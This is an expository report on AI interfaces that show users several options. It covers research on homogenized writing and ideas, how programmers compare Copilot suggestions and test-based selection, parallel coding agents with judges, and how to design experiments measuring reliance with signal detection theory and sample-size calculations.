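A menu of suggestions didn't keep essays varied either. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 experienced writers produce 300 essays on questions such as what students learn at school. They wrote a third of the essays without help. For the rest, they could press a key to see five continuations from either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on people's preferences. Writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time they asked, and about a third of the text came from the model, whichever one they used.

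Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The researchers used software to extract each essay's main points and group those that overlapped. By one cutoff, 94% of the points were distinct in essays written alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. The sentences people typed themselves were no more alike than in essays written alone, so the loss of variety came from the suggestions they accepted. Both models offered five options, so the number of options can't explain the difference between them. The experiment had no group that saw one suggestion at a time, so it can't show whether offering five is better or worse than offering one.

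Brainstorming produced a more extreme case. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed five earlier experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one, the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT overlapped with others, while every idea from people without AI was unique. Nine people with ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across the five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* attributes this partly to people often typing similar prompts. One of the experiments showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left little room for variety.

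Writing can also become less varied when one group starts to write like another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions made the Indians write more like the Americans, and even describe their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The researchers illustrate this with a writer who is thinking of the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone".

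This assistant offered one suggestion at a time. A list of several could have included both actors, but only if the model ranked an Indian star among its top few answers.

### How a varied set can make a group converge

Suppose 100 teachers each plan a school trip. Without AI, they would think of 20 kinds of trip, all equally common, so two teachers picked at random would have the same plan 5% of the time. Now suppose an assistant shows all of them the same five distinct ideas: a castle, a farm, a theatre, a beach and a science museum. If 40 teachers choose the castle, 25 the farm, 15 the theatre, 10 the beach and 10 the museum, two teachers picked at random would have the same plan 27% of the time. The effective number of trips, the measure used earlier for model outputs, falls from 20 to 4.3.

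To prevent this, the assistant could hold a pool of 40 different trips and show each teacher five at random. Each trip would then appear on one screen in eight, so no more than about 12.5% of the teachers could choose it. If all the trips are equally appealing, two teachers would choose the same trip 2.5% of the time, compared with 20% if everyone saw the same five. If all the teachers rank the trips in the same order, two of them would choose the same trip 7% of the time, compared with 100% if everyone saw the same five.

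Each teacher still sees five options, but when tastes agree, spreading the trips out for variety means that the best one on a teacher's screen is, on average, only about the seventh best of the 40. The assistant also needs 40 trips that really differ, and running the same prompt again for each teacher may not produce them, because a model that tends to suggest castles will put one on most screens. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment each got newly generated ideas, but their stories were still more alike than stories written without AI ideas.

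### A different set for each person

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) tested whether ideas from varied AI personas keep people's stories varied, using Doshi and Hauser's story task. GPT-4o wrote 300 story ideas in the voices of ten invented people, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for ideas from 30 runs of Doshi and Hauser's original prompt. Each writer could then see either one idea or up to five, drawn at random from the 300.

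Unlike in the original experiment, AI ideas didn't make the stories more alike. On the measure from that experiment, the stories scored 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one AI idea and 90.2 with up to five, and these differences could be due to chance. One analysis found that stories written with one AI idea were more varied than those written without AI, but a more cautious analysis didn't confirm this.

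This is encouraging, but the experiment had only 97 stories and no group with ideas from a single prompt, so the contrast comes from comparing two separate studies. Both studies relied on embeddings, and the experiments on metaphors for time suggested that personas can change the wording of answers more than their ideas. Wan and Kalman compared how alike the stories were but not how good they were, so it is unclear whether the personas' ideas improved the stories as much as the original ideas had.

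### When AI ideas add variety

AI ideas can also make a group's work more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. Before answering, people saw examples. In one condition, these were the six most recent answers from earlier participants. In others, they included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. People who saw many AI ideas gave more varied answers as a group, but their answers scored no higher for creativity when rated by software.

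Much of the difference from the story experiment comes from the comparison group. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who worked alone, whereas these volunteers always saw example ideas. When the examples came only from other participants, answers grew more alike as each person built on the last few answers. ChatGPT's ideas came from outside that chain and interrupted the convergence.

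A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, shows how both results can be true. In its simplest form, variety is the chance that two people picked at random produce different work. If a share x of people use the AI,

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B,

where H is the variety among people who work alone, A is the variety among people who use the AI, and B is the chance that work from one group differs from work from the other. Variety rises at first if B is greater than H, which means that the AI brings in ideas people rarely have. Suppose H is 80%, A is 40% and B is 95%. Variety then goes from 80% with no AI users to 83% when a quarter of people use it, 78% when half do and 40% when everyone does.

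In the researchers' own data, variety generally fell as more people used the AI. One of their eight tasks was to explain why stars were disappearing from the night sky. People suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, a passing cloud, or an artist erasing an illusion. The model's sample answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

### Making alternatives or only reading them

Product designers have long made several rough versions of a design before refining any, a practice called parallel prototyping. Someone designing a poster might sketch three layouts and show all three to a colleague. Comparing the layouts can reveal which features matter, and the designer may be less attached to any one of them.

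Designers who are shown several AI layouts can compare them as they would their own sketches, but may learn less from the comparison because they haven't thought each layout through. Ten designers who each sketch three posters draw on ten different backgrounds, but if the same model makes all 30, many will probably be alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found AI-generated ideas less varied than people's in all four studies it reanalysed.

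In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that refined their own ideas. The AI's ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings but made the group's metaphors less varied. Having the AI refine people's own ideas preserved that variety.

Nguyen and colleagues found that whether people contribute matters more than who writes the first draft. When people edited the AI's draft, or the AI finished theirs, the group's work was more varied than when people copied the AI's answer, but less varied than when they worked alone. People produced better work when the AI finished their drafts, but saved more time when they edited the AI's drafts. A designer who wants varied work could ask users for a rough idea first and then offer several ways to develop it, though this saves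 less time.

### Agents that choose for people

An AI agent can also choose for the user instead of offering options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared agents' choices with people's choices from the same lists. In their second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. A generic agent with no information about the person and a personalised agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history each picked the same number from the same lists. The table shows how much each agent's choices differed from people's own, measured as Cohen's d.

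| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (how far choices avoid popular items) | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of genres within one person's choices | +0.29 | No reliable difference |
| Variety of content within one person's choices | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Neither agent in the paper reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, although agents reduce both according to its subtitle. The generic agent chose far more popular items than people did but covered a wider range of genres. The personalised agent chose less popular items but kept each person to a narrower range of content.

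The first study fits the subtitle better. In it, GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed, and both kinds of agent favoured popular pages and narrowed the range of topics. But the researchers had no record of which page each user would have preferred, so they compared the agents with a random pick from each pair. The second study therefore gives a better comparison with human choice.

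The second study also ordered the lists people saw either randomly, by ChatGPT's general ranking, or by a ranking personalized to them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, but everyone could still see all 150 items. A menu of five chosen by the generic agent would have left out 145 of them, probably including most of the unusual ones.

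## Choosing among several pieces of AI-written code

A programmer choosing among several AI-written functions can run them and compare the results as well as read them. Few other kinds of AI answers are so easy to check; someone choosing among stories, for example, has to read them. If one function adds up a shopping basket correctly and another doesn't, it no longer matters which looks better.

Running a function to check it has two limits. It shows only what the function does with the inputs somebody tried, and it doesn't show whether the output is what the programmer wanted, which a short request may leave unclear. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a standard set of programming exercises. The request is for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore".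 A model may write a function that accepts "aa_bb_cc", which the wording allows, but the exercise's hidden solution accepts only two sequences, as in "aa_bb".

### Ten suggestions in a side pane

The early evidence comes from GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 mostly completed the code a programmer was typing. A keyboard shortcut opened a pane with up to ten suggestions. These were far worse than the suggestions of current systems, but the ways people handled a list of them may have changed less. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, think aloud while working on tasks such as finishing a chat program.

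Programmers who knew what they wanted used Copilot to type faster and rarely opened the pane. They opened it mainly when they were unsure how to proceed, and used it in three ways besides simply picking a suggestion:

- **Taking parts.** One person had forgotten how to create a certain data structure in Java and copied only the line that did so. Another read the first suggestion closely and, where it fell short, looked for similar ones that got that part right.
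- **Searching.** Several people used the pane where they would otherwise have searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They described their goal in a comment and read the suggestions to learn how to use an unfamiliar library.
- **Gauging confidence.** One programmer saw that several suggestions used the same command from a library new to him or her, and accepted the first. "It seems Copilot has seen this pattern enough," the programmer explained. As with any samples from one model, the repetition showed mainly that the model gave that command a high probability.

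Five of the 20 disliked the pane. It opened in a separate window, so they had to work out how each suggestion would fit into their own code. One of them spent a long time comparing suggestions and asked for the differences to be highlighted. Barke and colleagues also saw signs of anchoring. One person assumed that the top suggestion was closest to the request, and another studied the first suggestion and skimmed the rest. In a separate analysis of five programmers' livestreams, one streamer expected varied suggestions and was sometimes disappointed.

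Everyone in the study worked with the pane, and the researchers didn't score people's choices. The study therefore shows how programmers used ten suggestions, but not whether they wrote better code than they would have with one.

### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers sometimes choose a suggestion without judging it. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete a task with Copilot, then watch a recording and label what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took 22% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code.

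Another label covered accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. Programmers did this partly because the editor coloured Copilot's grey suggestions only after they accepted them. Copilot also sometimes offered one line at a time, and a line could depend on code that came two suggestions later. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

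The researchers call this behaviour frequent, but their figures suggest that it happened in a minority of cases. They counted 61 instances. Copilot made 1,024 suggestions and people accepted about a third, so at most about one in six accepted suggestions went in unchecked. The later editing isn't necessarily a sign of harm, since an unfinished line needs more work anyway. For a designer, the main lesson is that a count of accepted suggestions will include some that the programmer was only trying out.

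Whether people like to work this way seems to depend on temperament. In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues, 2026), 20 students in Auckland used the summer 2025 version of Copilot, which could edit several files from one request. A questionnaire had measured traits such as their attitude to risk and confidence in their own ability. Students who were comfortable with risk or liked to tinker accepted a change, ran it and undid it if it failed. "You can always go back," one said. Cautious students wanted to know beforehand whether a change would break something, but checking usually meant applying the change first. So some turned suggestions down, and others kept changes they were still unsure about.

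Less confident students tended to drop their own plans once Copilot offered a complete solution. One had wanted to solve the problem alone but went along with Copilot "because it kind of suggested it", in effect accepting the first answer. More confident students kept to their plans, and one complained that Copilot was "trying to force me down one thing".

Kerr and colleagues didn't test showing several options side by side, and they identified these differences by reading transcripts from seven to ten students at each end of a scale. Their findings suggest that a confident programmer might welcome a second approach, while a cautious one would be helped more by seeing each option's test results before applying any. Three complete solutions could be as discouraging as one for someone who gives up their plan as soon as a complete solution appears.

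### Seeing what each suggestion does

Programmers often run code by hand to check it, which takes more effort with each additional candidate. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that removes most of this effort. It lists five suggestions, and the programmer presses a button to insert one. Boxes beside the code then show each variable's value as the program runs, and they update when the programmer edits the code or swaps in another suggestion. This continuous display is called live programming.

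Of the 17 people in the study, 8 had the boxes and 9 had to run the code themselves. Everyone did the same two ten-minute tasks and saw the same five suggestions for each task. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, with ties going to the pair that comes first alphabetically, and none of the suggestions did this correctly. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

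All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly were among people without the boxes. Three people submitted code that mishandled ties, one of whom had trusted a false comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In the dog task, three people ran out of time before they had finished judging the suggestions. One had added print commands to each suggestion and run them in turn, but lost track: "I forgot which ones looked decent." The groups were small enough that the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.21 for each task).

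Five of the eight people with boxes found the problem with ties by looking at values from the middle of the program, where two pairs of letters had the same count. They could have missed it if they had seen only a correct-looking final answer. In the dog task, people with the boxes spent about 14% of their time reading the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for people without them, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. The boxes did not reduce these in the letter task. Ferdowsi and colleagues think this is because every suggestion there was wrong, so most of the work was fixing the code, which the boxes help with less.

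The evidence that the boxes help people tell similar suggestions apart is weaker, because it comes from interviews. Four people without boxes said the suggestions were hard to distinguish, and one described them as "all almost the same thing". Two people with boxes said seeing the values helped them choose.

### Tests that narrow the list

Even with the values displayed, the programmer has to think of a revealing input. TiCoder, a system by Fakhoury and colleagues, looks for one automatically. It uses tests that each pair an input with the output the code should give.

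1. The model writes several candidate functions and several tests.
2. The software runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one, so a split of four against four scores 1 and a split of seven against one scores 0.14. An even split removes half the candidates whichever way the user answers.
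4. It asks the user whether the test's expected output is right. If so, it drops the candidates that fail the test. If not, it drops those that pass.
5. After one or more rounds, it shows the remaining candidates along with the tests that the user approved.

In the study, 15 programmers each did three short Python tasks, one with a plain list of five suggestions and one with each of two versions of TiCoder. In the first version, they judged whether a test was right. In the second, they saw only the test's input and had to supply the output. Exactly one of the five suggestions was correct, and the programmers could run any of them.

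| | Plain list | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as was the lower mental load with both versions. The other differences from the plain list could have been chance. The researchers had picked tests that removed one or two wrong suggestions, so people who answered correctly then chose among three or four instead of five. The shorter list probably helped, but it can't explain the whole gain, because someone guessing would be right 20% of the time with five suggestions and 33% with three.

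People made more mistakes when supplying an output than when judging one. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. After a mistake like this, the software deletes the only correct candidate, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test. They also point out that people might have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

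To test the method on more tasks, the researchers simulated a user who always answers correctly. On 427 short exercises, a single answer from GPT-4 was right 67% of the time. After the simulated user answered one question about a test, TiCoder's top-ranked candidate was right 82% of the time. At least one of the 100 candidates was right for 87% of the exercises, and TiCoder ranked a correct candidate first in about 93% of those. Including a test in the original request raised accuracy only to 78%, because the model doesn't always write code that passes the test.

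These are upper limits, since real people make mistakes. The paper's headline figure is an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, but its published results for seven models give an average of about 34.

### A question that settles the choice

Suppose a programmer for an online shop asks for a function that gives the last day a customer can return an order, and adds that customers have a month. The assistant writes three versions. Version A adds 30 days to the order date. Version B uses the same date in the following month. Version C does the same as Version B but counts from the delivery date.

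The programmer tries an order placed and delivered on 1 April, and all three versions give 1 May, so they look interchangeable. The assistant can test them more thoroughly by inventing a few dozen orders, running all three versions on each, and looking for an order on which they give different dates.

| | Placed and delivered on 1 April | Placed on 1 March, delivered on 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 May | 31 March |
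| Version B | 1 May | 1 April |
| Version C | 1 May | 4 April |

The three versions give different answers for the second order, so the assistant can ask: "A customer orders on 1 March and the parcel arrives on 4 March. What is the last day to return it: 31 March, 1 April, 4 April or another day?" If the programmer picks 4 April, version C is the right one. This settles the choice without the programmer reading any code, and the answer becomes a test that will catch later changes that break the rule.

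If the programmer answers 3 April, which is 30 days after delivery, all three versions are wrong. With only a list of the versions, the programmer would have had to find that out alone or pick the one that looked best. The assistant can now write new versions and check them against that date.

A yes-or-no question is easier to answer, but one may not be enough. With three equally likely versions, asking "Is 4 April right?" identifies the right one a third of the time and otherwise leaves two, so it takes 1.7 questions on average. Asking the programmer to type the date would also separate all three, but the programmer might make the kind of slip that people made with the missing number. Offering the dates to choose from is a compromise that Fakhoury and colleagues didn't test.

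### Several agents at work on one task

A coding agent can write or change a whole program instead of one function. Developers can now give several agents the same task, as with Codex, and keep the attempt they prefer. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, the agents can run on models from different companies. Codecademy's *Cursor 2.0* describes developers reviewing the finished attempts side by side and accepting all or part of any of them. Cursor 3, released in April 2026, has a "best-of-n" command that runs one task on several models and compares the outcomes, according to *Cursor+Multi Agents*, a user's notes on the product.

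Each agent works in its own copy of the project's files, known as a worktree, because agents that share files overwrite each other's changes. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that this separates only the code. The agents may still share a database, so one agent's test data can make another's program fail. A developer who compares attempts by running them could reject a good one because of another agent's test data.

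A system that uses several coding agents may still produce only one program, leaving the user nothing to choose between. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate work to helpers. When it was allowed but not asked to delegate, it had the helpers probe a reference program and wrote the code itself. When the researchers asked for parallel work, it had the helpers write separate modules and then joined them together.

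Whole attempts at a task are much harder to compare than single functions. Evidence on how developers choose among them is still mostly anecdotal, but complaints on Cursor's forum are consistent with this. In the thread *Cursor 2.2*, one user reported that agents sometimes produce "wildly different file names and structures", which makes comparison difficult. In *What's the point of multiple agents?*, another found each agent's code hard to read and compare, and wanted to compare how the results worked for a user. For a web page, that could mean opening three versions in adjacent windows and clicking the same buttons in each.

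Some agents offer alternative plans before writing any code. A plan can't be run, so the developer has to judge it by reading. The agent can help by finding a case that the plans would handle differently and asking what should happen. If one plan keeps customers' baskets in the browser and another keeps them on the shop's server, the agent can ask whether a customer who fills a basket on a phone should also see it on a laptop. If the answer still leaves two plans, the agent may be able to build a rough version of each in a few minutes for the developer to try.

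### Leaving the choice to a judge

Reading three attempts takes time, so some products now suggest a winner. Cursor 2.2 added a judge that evaluates the attempts once all the agents have finished, picks one and explains why in a comment. CoderFlow's *Judging* describes judge agents that have read-only access to the attempts and score them for quality, correctness and completeness.

Whether a judge or a person chooses, accuracy is coverage (the chance that at least one attempt works) times selection accuracy (the chance of picking a working attempt when there is one). If each of three attempts works 60% of the time, independently of the others, at least one works 94% of the time. A judge that picks a working attempt in 90% of those cases delivers a working program 84% of the time. A judge that picks at random delivers one 60% of the time, the same as a single attempt, but requires three. If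 the agents tend to fail at the same tasks, so that at least one attempt works only 70% of the time, the first judge's rate falls to 63%.

A judge that only reads the code can miss problems that running it would reveal. *ParEVO* (2026), which describes a system that writes code to run on many processors at once, cites earlier work that found language models unreliable at checking low-level code of this kind. The system therefore runs each candidate through five rounds of stress tests and gives a score of zero to any that takes too long or gives inconsistent outputs. It keeps the three best performers to develop further, plus five that differ from each other, so that one early leader doesn't shape all the later candidates.

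Another method, S*, chooses between finished candidates in pairs. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains that a language model invents inputs on which two programs behave differently, and the software runs both to see which gives the better output. This is the same search that found the March order, except that no user is asked which output is right. It works when the request determines the correct output, as with sorting a list or adding up a basket. It would fail for the return deadline, because all three dates fit the request and only someone who knows the shop's policy can say which is right. In such cases, an automatic judge should ask the developer.

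## Testing whether an interface with several options works

Suppose a company builds an assistant for car mechanics. The mechanic describes the symptoms, and the assistant lists the three most likely faults. The company wants to know whether mechanics diagnose more cars correctly with this list than with only the most likely fault. It should first check the lists without users, because that takes little effort and may show that an experiment isn't worth running.

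### Checking the options without users

The company takes 300 past repairs for which it knows the real fault and runs the assistant on each one.

- **Coverage.** Say the first answer is right in 70% of repairs and the list contains the right fault in 85%. The list then beats the single answer only if mechanics pick the right fault more than 82% of the time when it is there. With 300 repairs, the margin of error on the 85% is about 4 points.
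- **Omissions.** The list misses the fault in 45 repairs, and someone should read all of them. If 20 are electrical faults, mechanics who rely on the list will keep missing the same kind. If several are brake faults, the company may decide not to release the list at all.
- **Effective number of options.** Sort each list's entries by fault, as with the ten samples earlier. A number near 1 means that the three entries are usually versions of one fault.

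For longer answers, the Vendi score gives an effective number without anyone sorting the answers into groups. Software scores how similar each pair of answers is and puts the scores in a square table. It then calculates the table's eigenvalues, which show how much separate variation the table contains, and uses them in the earlier formula in place of the groups' shares. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to the number of answers, when they have nothing in common. Doubling the number of distinct kinds doubles the score, according to *The Vendi Score* (2022).

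The Vendi score can be low even for a good set. Three answers with a similarity of 0.7 to one another score 1.9, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 0.7 is typical of answers with different ideas. The company should compare its lists' scores with those of sets that a person has judged to be varied, not with the maximum of 3.

### Setting up the experiment

If the lists pass, the company can recruit mechanics.

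1. **Fix the answers.** Generate every list once and save it. People who see one answer should see the first entry of the same list, so that the AI is equally accurate for everyone.
2. **Assign people at random to three groups.** One group works without AI, one sees a single answer and one sees three.
3. **Use many cases.** From a pool of 100 repairs, give each mechanic 20 at random.
4. **Choose the deciding measure in advance.** Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever measure favours the new design.

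The group without AI shows whether the AI helps at all and how often mechanics make the same mistakes as the AI on their own. Many experiments instead ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which did this. But writing down an answer may make people stick to it, and most products show their suggestions straight away. If the product won't ask for a first answer, a separate group without AI is the better choice.

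The unaided answers can also be used to test a different method, in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated how accurate this would be on ten datasets of decisions between two choices, such as whether a video was fake. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. With more than two possible faults, the second mechanic might name a third one and leave the tie unbroken.

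If the task has no right answer, such as writing an advert for the garage, the company can use the same three groups but needs different measures. Outsiders can rate the finished adverts without knowing which group wrote them. The company should also check for homogenization by comparing how varied the adverts are across each group.

### Why accuracy and trust aren't enough

Two interfaces can lead to the same accuracy but different mistakes. The counts in this table are made up. Each group makes 1,000 decisions, and the AI's first answer is right in 700 of them.

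| Invented counts | No AI | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first answer right (700): people gave it | 490 | 630 | 595 |
| AI's first answer wrong (300): people gave it | 90 | 180 | 120 |
| AI's first answer wrong (300): people gave the right answer | 110 | 60 | 95 |
| Right overall | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Underreliance | – | 10% | 15% |
| Overreliance | – | 60% | 40% |

Here, underreliance is a share of the 700 cases and overreliance is a share of the 300. If the company divided both by 1,000, the rates would change whenever the AI became more or less accurate, even if people behaved the same way.

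With three answers, people copied 60 fewer wrong answers but got only 35 more of those cases right. In the other 25, they named a different wrong fault. People without AI also gave the AI's wrong answer 90 times (first column), so part of the 60% is coincidence.

With separate accuracy rates for cases where the first answer is right and cases where it is wrong, the company can predict what will happen when the model improves. If the first answer becomes right 85% of the time and people behave as before, accuracy will be 79.5% with the single answer and 77% with the list. The company couldn't predict this difference from the overall averages, which are both 69%.

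Some researchers measure reliance using only the cases where a person's own first answer differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the two already match, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The researchers then calculate how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. These rates are more informative, but they require a first answer from every participant.

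Users' stated trust is a poor measure of whether an interface works. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists' ratings also did not identify the most effective form of AI help.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Suppose mechanics examine 100 cars that need new brakes and 100 that don't. The hit rate, H, is the share of cars with bad brakes that they call bad. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of cars with good brakes that they call bad. Then

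sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%, −0.84 for 20% and −0.39 for 35%. A higher d′ means people are better at telling bad brakes from good ones. A c of 0 means they lean neither way, a negative c means they say "bad" readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to say it.

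| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 90% |
| False alarms | 20% | 35% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67 |
| c | 0 | −0.45 |
| Bad brakes missed, out of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Good brakes replaced, out of 100 | 20 | 35 |

Mechanics tell faulty brakes from good ones equally well with both versions, but they are more likely to recommend replacement with version B. Accuracy is 80% with version A and 77.5% with version B, a difference that a small study would probably miss. Version B leads to 10 fewer missed faults and 15 more needless replacements, so it is the better choice if missing a fault is more than 1.5 times as bad as replacing good brakes.

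The same measures can describe how people treat AI advice if following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm. For the made-up counts, d′ is 1.0 with one answer and 1.3 with three, while c rises from −0.8 to −0.4. In this example, people shown three answers are a little better at telling right advice from wrong and less inclined to accept whatever comes first.

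Berger and colleagues found the opposite tendency. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any.

### A bias behind equal accuracy

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare five interfaces. They analysed data from 290 people in the UK, who each solved 20 word puzzles. In each puzzle, people saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. Those with AI help saw prepared GPT-4 output, which was right 70% of the time.

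The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′. They did differ in c.

| What people saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| The tools to explore, but no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

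People who saw a recommendation were more willing to say that the theme was there. In two of the three groups with recommendations, this willingness grew between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles. People with only the exploration tools were about as willing to say the theme was there as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a plain recommendation.

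The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't necessarily harmful. The baseline c was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say a theme was present. If d′ were 1, the largest shift would raise hits from about 25% to 37% and false alarms from about 5% to 9%, which would be an improvement if there were equal numbers of true and false themes. The shift would be worse where false alarms do more harm, as in the researchers' example of an analyst who identifies suspects. The measure also can't show why people said yes more often. They may have demanded less evidence or followed an AI that said yes more often than they would have.

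The researchers also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. But their participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals. None of the five groups saw a plain list of several answers, so the study supports the method of measurement more than any claim about lists.

d′ and c are unreliable when each person judges only a few cases. Someone who catches every bad brake has a hit rate of 100%, which makes z infinite. A common fix is to cap the rate at (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of cases, as described in WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics teaching page. With five bad brakes and five good ones, a perfect mechanic then gets 80% hits and 20% false alarms, the same as version A. Pooling people's decisions in one statistical model avoids much of this problem.

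### Faults that spoil the comparison

Several common faults leave marks in the data that a reader can look for.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The task is a single question | Results don't vary between questions, because there is only one, so the margin of error covers only differences between people |
| The format changes the model's accuracy | Scoring the AI's answers alone gives a different result for each group |
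| The texts differ in length | Reading time rises with the word count, and the effect of the options can't be separated from the effect of the length |
| There is no group without AI | The overreliance rate includes mistakes that people would have made anyway |
| The AI is wrong in too few cases | The overreliance rate moves in big jumps, and leaving out one case can reverse the finding |

Lee and colleagues' experiment with conflicting passages used only one question, so recruiting more people would not have shown whether another question gives the same result. In the radiology experiment, the format changed both GPT-4's accuracy and the length of its text. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in so few cases that each one counted for 14 to 25 points of overreliance.

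Saving one list per case, as in the plan above, prevents the second fault. The company can address the third by adding a group that sees one answer with an explanation as long as the whole list. It can address the last by including more cases in which the first answer is wrong, then weighting the results to match how often that really happens. It shouldn't add too many of these cases, since mechanics who notice that the AI is wrong half the time will stop trusting it.

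### How many people

Suppose the company expects 70% accuracy with one answer and wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 decisions.

This would be enough if every decision came from a different person. Twenty decisions by one mechanic tell the company less than 20 decisions by 20 mechanics, because good mechanics are good on most cases. To allow for this, multiply by

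1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of decisions per person and r is how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.1, which a pilot study should check, the multiplier is 2.9. The company then needs about 3,620 decisions per group, which means 181 mechanics in each group and 543 in all.

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. A study of that size, with participants split into three groups and all making the same 20 decisions, could reliably detect a difference of 6 or 7 points, but not 5.

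Overreliance needs its own sample size calculation, because it can be measured only on cases where the first answer is wrong. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50% takes about 385 independent decisions per group. The same method gives 97 people per group if the AI is wrong in 6 of each person's 20 cases, and 212 if it is wrong in 2. None of these calculations accounts for differences between cases, which is another reason to draw the cases from a pool of 100 repairs.

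### What a live product's logs can show

Once the assistant is in use, its logs record which option people pick, how long they take, whether they choose "none of these" and whether they change their minds. If the company randomly shows some mechanics one answer and others three, it can use the logs to compare these behaviours between the two versions. It can also measure the position effect by shuffling the options on some requests, as in the calculation with two drafts.

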